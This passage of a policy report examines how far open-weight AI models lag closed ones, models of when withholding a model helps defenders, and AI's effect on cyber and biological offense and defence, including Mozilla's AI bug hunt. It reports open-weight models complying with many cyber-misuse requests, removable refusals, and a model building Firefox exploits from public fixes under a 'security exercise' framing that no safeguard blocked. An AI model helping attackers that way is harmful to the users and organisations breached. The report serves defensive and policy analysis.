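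| Epoch AI, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *SoK*, November | Cybersecurity | Several, on 12 tests | About 8 months (5.4 to 10) |

In cybersecurity, an attacker who relies on open-weight models has recently had to wait roughly four to eight months. That wait may be getting shorter, since AISI measured a longer lag, six to ten months, for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

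Biology has no comparable figure in months. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave eight models 25 tasks based on recent biomedical studies. When given data and tools, the four open-weight models passed 70% of the tasks on average and the four closed models passed 89%. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81%. These tasks measure ordinary research skill, and the gap in scores does not show how long the open models will take to catch up.

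Many older biology tests have also become too easy to distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in these tests no longer provide useful information, although some difficult ones still do. If two models score near the maximum, the test cannot show whether one is four or twelve months behind the other.

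### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them unpublished, and put the lag at eight months. V4 Pro scored 90% to Claude Opus 4.6's 91% on a well-known set of science questions, but 44% to 60% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language.

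Public tests can understate how far open models lag, because developers can choose tests on which their models do well and the answers can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Private tests, however, can exaggerate the lag. People who run them often use an outside company to host an open-weight model, and the paper warns that poor hosting may lower the model's score.

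The length of the delay also depends on the kind of task. On short security exercises, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much a model's lag behind the leading closed models can vary between tasks. When it came out in July, users ranked its writing above that of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on a test in which models try to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading closed models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Someone who judged the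 lag by the user rankings would have greatly underestimated how much capability a restriction on the closed models still kept from attackers.

Estimates of the same model can also conflict within cybersecurity. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *SoK* could not distinguish an open-weight model from a restricted one that appeared four months earlier. But Epoch's broader index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than measuring one, especially if the test is small.

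All these figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the level of a new open-weight one. But a company deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long others will take to match that model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model only 3.4 months older, with a score of 51 on a general index, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. If a closed model is an unusually large advance, matching it may take much longer than the usual lag. AISI said the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had jumped so far that the earlier lag was a poor guide to when open models would catch up.

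### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even after a developer publishes a model's weights, many people lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3 (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). A small criminal group might pay a hosting company to run the model, but the company could notice the misuse and close the account.

Smaller models gradually remove that obstacle. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match what the best models can do. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a certain test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. The score was modest, and some of the models may have been trained to do well on the test without being equally useful elsewhere. Still, a tenfold reduction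 can allow a capability that once required a data centre to run on a laptop.

Running costs have fallen as well. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later, on security tasks that both models solved every time. It calculated an average cost of $12.50 for the older model and $0.28 for the newer one. These figures are based on advertised prices, so an attacker's actual costs could differ. At that ratio, the money for 100 attempts with the older model would pay for more than 4,000 with the newer one.

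Small models are a particular problem for controls on computer chips. Puri simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and fake-image campaigns based on real cases. Ten older chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would have been enough for any of them, provided that small models could do the work well. The ordinary uses Puri examined, such as transcribing phone calls and predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate work.

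### Routes to a substitute

An attacker can get around a restriction without waiting for open weights. Rival companies may offer a similar hosted model with weaker safeguards, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already seen attackers use illicitly resold accounts. A well-funded group could steal the weights or train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation.

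Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many requests for exploits, which leaves imitators fewer answers to learn from. If so, a company's filters slow down some of its imitators as well as its dishonest customers.

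Closing one route may achieve little while others stay open. Suppose an attacker has four independent routes to a substitute, each taking four years on average. The attacker needs only one to succeed, so the average wait is one year. Closing one route lengthens it to 16 months. But if one of the four takes only three months on average, closing the other three lengthens the wait from about two and a half months to three. Better protection for a model's weights therefore does little to delay someone who can easily buy a resold account.

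To be useful for misuse, a substitute must also comply with harmful requests. In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyber misuse (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026). An answer counted as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model gave such answers to 44% of the requests, the highest rate of the six. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

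These rates measure how easily a person can get an answer, not whether the answer works. Another AI model judged the responses. Each test was a single request, so a persistent attacker might do better. The 44% also leaves out anything a user could gain by removing the open model's refusals.

Other tests of open-weight models had similar results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. In biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost every dangerous question, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

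Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, how long any restriction lasts also depends on China's rules. According to Commey, the Chinese government was promoting open-source AI at home and abroad in July 2026. Its rules for public AI services apply within China and give it no power to recall copies held elsewhere. American chip controls may slow training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained.

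### Who waits longest

Commey's paper models these delays mathematically, dividing the people affected into three groups. Skilled attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can seek a substitute in several ways. Unskilled attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers without special access.

Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding an adequate substitute is the same every week, however long it has already searched. If the group finds one at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If the company releases its model immediately, everyone has it right away, so the release benefits only those who would otherwise still be waiting.

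The table applies this to a period of one year, using the rates that Commey chose as an illustration.

| Group | Rate λ per year | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute after a year | Share who gain from immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 13 months | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 50% | 50% |
| Unskilled attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100% |

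With these rates, a restriction gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Commey proves that this happens exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. Commey adds up the time each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. If that weight declines at rate ρ (rho) and a group finds substitutes at rate λ, the group's total is λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ)), which always increases with λ. Commey sets ρ at 0.35, so a year of access counts about 30% less if it comes a year later. The total is then about 2.1 weighted years for skilled attackers and 1.9 for defenders.

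The company may still be right to restrict the model. A restriction holds back unskilled attackers most, because they have the fewest alternatives, and a release would give them nearly the full benefit of the model. The model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but each attacker who gets the model gains five times as much from it as a defender does, so release adds slightly more to attack than to defence.

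Attackers may also be slower than defenders to find substitutes, in which case a restriction delays the people it is meant to delay. For example, isolated extremist groups might find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and well-connected banks at a rate of 1.5. After a year, 82% of those attackers but only 22% of those defenders would still lack a substitute, and so would have benefited from an immediate release.

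If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, a company does nothing to stop that state by withholding its own. Commey concludes that the company can then justify the restriction only if it prevents enough other misuse and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders lose.

Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitutes independently. This fits stolen weights and resold accounts better than open-weight releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals and hospitals can download them on the same day, and unskilled attackers may have a substitute too. The more important difference is then how quickly each group can put the model to use. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

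### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window creates a real head start only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's formula for the chance of this uses three quantities:

- μ (mu) is the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, so they take 1/μ years on average.
- λ is the rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute.
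- τ (tau) is the length of the window in years.

At time t, the chance that neither side has finished is e^(−μt) × e^(−λt), or e^(−(μ+λ)t). In the next short moment, dt, the defenders finish with a chance of μ × dt. Multiplying the two gives the chance that they finish at that moment and ahead of the attackers. Adding up all such moments from the start of the window to its end gives:

Chance that defenders finish in time = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

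The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes, and the fraction in front is the chance that the defenders were first. A longer window increases only the part in brackets, so the result cannot exceed μ/(μ+λ).

| Average time for defenders | Average time for attackers | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
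| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 6 months (λ = 2) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 24 months (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The top row uses Commey's main illustration, and the bottom row uses Commey's example of a nearly useless window. The middle row sets the attackers' average wait at six months, close to the recent open-weight lag in cybersecurity. That lag is only a rough guide, because an attacker with a resold account would wait less and one who struggles to run a large model would wait longer.

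Faster repairs can help more than extra time. In the top row, doubling a three-month window raises the chance of success from 0.42 to 0.60, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 0.65. In the bottom row, extending the window from one year to two has almost no effect, but doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance from 0.11 to 0.20. A company with a fixed budget might therefore do better to pay engineers to install patches than to delay its release by another few months.

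In Commey's formula, attackers can catch up at any time, whereas in the game by Landolt and colleagues they stay a generation behind until the window closes. But the formula treats protection as a single event instead of a series of steps. Finishing all the steps in the first few weeks is unlikely, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of very short windows. It also assigns no value to protection that arrives late, although a patch installed a month after attackers get the model can still prevent years of break-ins.

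### Comparing the policies

Commey then compares four policies for a model that a company has already built:

- Controlled access keeps the model hosted or limited to approved users.
- A defender-first window ends with the release of open weights that have safeguards.
- Safeguarded open weights are available to everyone immediately, with refusals that a skilled user can remove.
- Minimally restricted open weights are also available immediately, but with few safeguards.

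Each policy gets a score that combines its benefits, the continuing harm from attackers, and a single penalty for losses that cannot be undone, such as those from weights that nobody can recall. With Commey's main set of values, the defender-first window scores slightly higher than safeguarded open weights. The window scores best at 1.72 years, but Commey advises against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

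Most of the values are guesses, so Commey varied 13 of them and repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

Each share is the percentage of tested combinations in which a policy came out best, not the probability that the policy is right. Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges chosen for the purpose, and nobody knows whether the real values are equally likely to fall anywhere in those ranges. The shares also depend on how wide the ranges are. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

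The comparison is more useful for identifying which facts matter most. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the quarter with the least misuse by unskilled attackers, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes made less difference, with controlled access best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. Showing that a rival will soon catch up therefore answers only part of the case for restriction. Critics also need to show that unskilled attackers would do little harm with the model, or that wide access would bring large benefits.

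The good result for safeguarded open weights depends on the doubtful assumption that the safeguards prevent much of the misuse by unskilled attackers. Commey's main set of values puts the share prevented at 62%, and the 2,048 combinations use values between 30% and 85%. Tests by Scale AI and CAISI suggest that current open-weight models often help with misuse without any tampering. AISI also notes that people can redistribute a model after removing its safeguards, so an unskilled attacker may only need to find an altered copy. If the safeguards deter hardly anyone, this policy is much closer to releasing the weights with few safeguards, which was rarely the best choice.

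Commey lists several quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long different defenders take to turn access into working protection and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do. Anthropic and OpenAI could get a first real estimate of μ from the programmes they already run by recording when each member gets a model, when it finishes a repair and when its users install the repair.

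## Who gains more from the same AI in cybersecurity

When a restriction ends, a bank and the criminals who want to rob it may have the same AI model. Who gains more then depends on what each can do with it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. For example, attackers choose whom to attack and when, but they have to get past every layer of a defence.

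A list like this doesn't show which advantages matter most. Researchers have tried to work that out with theory, and since spring 2026 there has also been practical evidence.

### When knowledge helps the defender

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research that someone could misuse increases or reduces misuse. They consider how much attackers gain to depend mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers, and whether they can understand and apply it. A state agency may gain little from a published flaw that it could have found itself, and a beginner may gain little because the description is too technical. Attackers between these two levels of skill gain the most. Ready-made attack code lets less skilled people benefit too, and a capable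 AI model probably has a similar effect.

Shevlane and Dafoe leave out a common excuse for publishing, that another researcher would soon have published the same thing. Because every researcher could say this, Shevlane and Dafoe want each one to ask what the whole field should do.

Both factors also apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

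A programmer can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Attackers can often find the same flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

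Locks are different because they have to be replaced by hand. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn that people who debate AI research have borrowed too many conclusions from software security. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 for several months in 2019, one critic objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. But many kinds of AI misuse exploit social habits instead of faulty code. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software patch can't change. A program that detects fake voices might have to monitor private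 calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices.

An AI model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. Programmers can patch each flaw it finds. But releasing the model lets anyone willing to pay for the search find every flaw the model can detect. Defenders then have to find and repair a large number of flaws before attackers use them.

### Two searchers and ten flaws

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment by the same proportion. It compares defence to building a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border achieves little, because an invader can go round it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful.

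In their cybersecurity version, an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. A flaw that the attacker has found and the defender has not is called a zero-day. Suppose the software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two searches are independent, any flaw that the attacker finds has a D/N chance of being one that the defender has found too. This gives:

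Expected number of zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days. If AI doubles what both sides find, to four flaws each, the number rises to 2.4. Another doubling, to eight flaws each, brings it back to 1.6, and once both sides find all ten there are none. Equal progress helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them.

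Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, the defender also has to write a patch and get users to install it, so the table adds two cases in which defenders fix only some of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
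| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

The balance turns in the defender's favour only in the first of these cases. The algebra shows that if defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, better searching on both sides always gives the attacker more to use. So whether the same AI eventually favours defence depends on repair as well as discovery.

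The two sides' searches may also overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that two sides with highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than two human teams would, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case, both sides run the same model and get identical lists. If the defender runs it first and repairs everything on the list, the attacker has no zero-days, however good the model is. This is a reason to give defenders at least the models that attackers already have.

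### Whether repairs keep up with attackers

The ten-flaw example assumes that programmers add no new flaws. Real software keeps changing, so new flaws appear while defenders are still repairing old ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue. Each flaw stays hidden until the defender finds it, then waits its turn for repair. Meanwhile, each attacker working on the flaw may attract others, and leaves after exploiting it once.

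The outcome depends on three speeds:

- The discovery rate, δ (delta), is how quickly the defender finds a given flaw.
- The effective patching rate is μ − γ, where μ (mu) is the number of flaws the defender can repair per unit of time and γ (gamma) is the number of new ones that appear.
- The growth rate of attackers is κ (kappa) = λ − θ, where λ (lambda) is the rate at which each attacker attracts another and θ (theta) is the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and leaves.

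The effective patching rate is the number of flaws a team can repair each month minus the number of new ones that appear, so delays grow sharply as the team nears capacity. If the team can repair ten flaws a month and eight new ones appear, the average time from discovery to repair is 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. If nine appear, it doubles to a month.

Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows at a rate (κ) lower than both the discovery rate (δ) and the effective patching rate. The chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after time t is e^(−δt), while the number of attackers working on it grows roughly as e^(κt). The product of the two is e^((κ−δ)t), which keeps growing if κ is larger than δ. The few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time then push the average up without limit, even though most flaws may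 attract few attacks or none.

In the paper's main example, AI makes both sides twice as capable, yet the defender goes from a manageable position to an unlimited expected loss. The first two rows of the table show this example, and the other rows apply the same formula to different assumptions.

| Case | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
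| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubles how fast attackers arrive, and how fast defenders find and patch flaws | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No limit |
| As above, and each attacker also finishes twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | About 7 |
| Everything doubles, including the number of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |
| Starting point, with a quarter fewer new flaws | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 9 |

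The alarming result in the second row occurs only if AI brings in more attackers without helping any of them finish sooner. If they also finish and leave twice as fast, the defender ends up much better off than at the start. But that may be too hopeful, because an attacker with a working exploit can use it on many victims. In a September campaign that Cosandal and colleagues cite, one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly published flaws in the office printing software PaperCut and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

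The number of attackers in the world is also limited, so no real average is infinite. In a second version of the model by Cosandal and colleagues, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw and the total stays finite. All the rates in their examples are illustrative, so the model cannot show which side is winning.

It is more useful for deciding what to improve. The slower of discovery and patching limits how many attackers the defender can withstand, and speeding up the other does little. If extra speed costs the same in both, a fixed budget is best spent making the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. In the main example discovery became the slower step, but AI programmes for defenders have often had the opposite problem. Schneier pointed out in the spring that almost none of the flaws found through Project Glasswing had a patch yet. A defender in that position would gain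 more from faster patching than from a model that finds more flaws.

### What Mozilla did with Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has sped up both finding and repairing security flaws. Its engineers first searched the code with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use, and repaired 22 flaws. They then got early access to Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 contained repairs for 271 flaws the newer model had found.

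Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that an attacker could have triggered 180 of the flaws while someone browsed normally. Another 80 required unusual steps by the victim, and 11 were minor. One flaw had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. Including flaws found in other ways, Mozilla fixed 423 in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

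AI-written bug reports have burdened other open-source maintainers because a false one takes little effort to produce but a long time to disprove. Mozilla avoided this by requiring the model to show that each bug was real, by writing a test that made Firefox misuse its memory while a separate program watched for such errors. If the program detected nothing, the model had to keep trying. An engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) counted fewer than 15 false alarms in total. This method suits memory errors because a program can detect them. It is harder to apply to a flaw that lets one customer see another's bank statement, because someone first has to specify who is allowed to see what.

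The repairs still took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the repairs and managed the releases. A much smaller team, such as PHP's, would struggle to match this.

These 271 repairs did not prevent 271 attacks, because an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over Firefox. The browser runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few powers. Mozilla also rates a flaw as serious if it causes a dangerous kind of crash, without checking whether anyone could build a real attack from it. But removing one flaw can make several others useless to an attacker who needed it to reach them.

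Mozilla's older protections also worked against Mythos Preview. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by altering the templates that other objects in its code inherit from, and Mozilla had responded by locking the templates instead of repairing each case. Mozilla's logs recorded many failed attempts by Mythos Preview to use this route. Extra layers of protection like this can offset a large increase in attacks. If AI lets attackers make 100 times as many attempts, two new layers that each stop nine in ten attempts would cancel the increase, as long as the same trick does not defeat both.

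Mozilla concludes that defenders can now win, because a browser has a finite number of flaws and AI makes it cheap to find them all. Until now, an attacker could spend months of expert work looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If machines can find everything that experts can, that work no longer gives the attacker an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the same argument about the later stage, which Mozilla thinks it is approaching.

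They had not reached it by autumn. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in code written since April, and others may have been too subtle for the earlier model. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes, and Mozilla began distributing updates. The same model produced 948 working exploits that would give an intruder more control over a Linux computer, so its skill can easily help attackers as well as defenders.

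### From a published fix to a working attack

Each repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the update that contains it reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment on how an attacker could use this delay. The researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out, between September 17 and October 26. They wanted it to produce a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

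GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attack took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 in total, including on building the test environment. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise. A real attacker could have given the same description.

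The fix alone did not always reveal enough to complete an attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a memory flaw revealed by an upcoming fix to read and change data inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file until the model found further steps to get past them. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on October 27.

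Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues caution that such attempts might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. Still, the result suggests that well-defended software can resist an attacker with good AI, at least for a while.

Before such models, this work took much longer. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 study in which researchers needed about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit, and a British government survey on how quickly businesses install updates. The table compares these times with the recent ones.

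| What happens | Time |
|---|---|
| Human researchers turn a flaw into an exploit (2017 study) | About 3 weeks on average |
| GLM-5.3 builds an attack on Firefox from a published fix | 12 to 48 hours |
| AI agents achieve their first break-in in the PaperCut campaign | Under 4 hours |
| Firefox and Chrome release updates | Every week |
| Businesses aim to install security updates | Within 2 weeks, at the 32% of British businesses with such a policy |

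The times come from different software and different tasks, so the table cannot show exactly how much faster attackers have become. But attackers are now probably ready before businesses install updates, rather than after. A business that installed updates within two weeks would often have been protected before an attacker who needed three weeks was ready, but an attacker who needs two days could have 12 days to break in.

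Weekly updates leave users exposed for a time, even if their browser installs them automatically. If a fix becomes public one day after an update and goes out with the next, users wait six days for it. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack from the fix would have four days to use it. Mozilla also made hundreds of fixes in April, up from a few dozen in a typical month, which gave attackers far more clues.

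Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, then releasing them faster. Keeping source code secret helps less than it used to. Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out the flaw that a Windows update fixes by examining the update, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

By autumn, attackers were widely using such tools. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate was now more than seven times as high. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting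 critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The Japanese figure is the most worrying because it counts reported breaches, not just attempts. It doesn't show how many involved AI, though many are thought to have. A single break-in at a supplier can also lead several of its customers to file reports.

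The British agency judged that the attacks it had seen were not new and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, which suggests AI has not given attackers a decisive advantage. But many organisations don't follow good practice. In the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of British businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the previous year. Most had not suffered for their weak security. Murphy and Stone argue that weakly defended companies have long outnumbered the attackers with the skill and time to break into them. Before AI, a person had to choose the target, adapt the attack and find a way through each company's systems, so criminals concentrated on the victims most likely to pay.

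AI changes that calculation even without new techniques. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one in ten chance of earning $5,000, so it brings in $500 on average. If it takes $2,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time, it isn't worth trying. If AI agents can do it for $100, it is, and so are thousands of similar attacks. The company's defences are as weak as before, but it is no longer too small to bother with. This would explain why attacks rose so quickly while their methods stayed the same. It also qualifies Saxe's view that skilled attackers gain little from better models, since they can break into far more places even if they may not be able to break into anything new.

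Figures on attacks cannot show whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI overall. A company may report a breach, but nobody reports a break-in that never happened because Mozilla had repaired the flaw in April. The autumn's figures do show that many attackers have adopted AI faster than their victims have.

### Maintained software and forgotten systems

For software with a strong security team, the hardest period may be fairly short. Old flaws are being found faster than anyone planned for, and every repair starts a race between users installing the patch and attackers exploiting the flaw. The race matters less once developers can find flaws before releasing the code. Murphy and Stone give the example of SQLite, a widely used database program. Google used AI to find a flaw in it that human reviewers had missed, and developers repaired it before the affected version came out,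 so attackers could not exploit it and users did not need a patch.

Mozilla plans to do this routinely by having AI check each change as programmers submit it. In the queue model, such checks reduce the number of new flaws, and reducing them by a quarter cut the expected exploits per flaw from 34 to 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run would clearly favour defence if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems and do so faster than new ones appeared.

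AI may also make new flaws harder to find. Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and their flaws could grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Companies will probably also have more software to protect. Defenders could therefore spend years working with better tools without getting ahead, even in well-run projects.

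The outlook is worse for systems that nobody can easily repair, such as old industrial controls or a program whose maker has closed down. Flaws in these systems often remain even after defenders find them. As in the last column of the ten-flaw table, every improvement in searching helps attackers, and the advantage never shifts to defenders. The attackers' short-run advantage therefore lasts as long as the equipment does, which may be decades.

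Their owners can still put protection around them, for example by disconnecting a pump's controls from the internet. The lasting fix is to replace the old software, and researchers have proposed using AI to rewrite it automatically in programming languages that prevent many memory errors. That would be a large job even for a well-staffed organisation. Mozilla says it cannot stop all its other work to rewrite its decades-old code. A water company would also have to test the new program on pumps it cannot switch off.

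## Why the balance differs in biology

Protecting people from a new virus is more like protecting those pumps than like updating a browser. A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of computers within hours. Scientists who identify a new virus have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it, manufacture it and get it to clinics, where staff give it to one patient at a time. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally quick, took about 11 months to go from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and the virus kept spreading in the meantime.

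Giving both sides better AI is also less likely to eventually favour the defender in biology than in software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of ten software flaws, attackers have nothing left to exploit once defenders have found and repaired all ten. A biologist who uses AI to predict a dangerous virus cannot repair the human body in the same way, and nobody can vaccinate the public against every virus that someone might make.

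But a biological attack is also harder to carry out. An attacker can copy and send a software exploit for almost nothing, whereas a biological weapon requires materials, equipment, somewhere to work and practical skill. A hacker's AI agent can retry a failed attack within minutes, while a beginner in a laboratory can lose weeks to a failed experiment and have no idea what went wrong. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. How far AI shifts the balance therefore depends on whether it helps people with laboratory work as well as with work on a computer.

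### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest public test of this is a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

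The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
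| What outside forecasters had expected | 27% | 12% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed one core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

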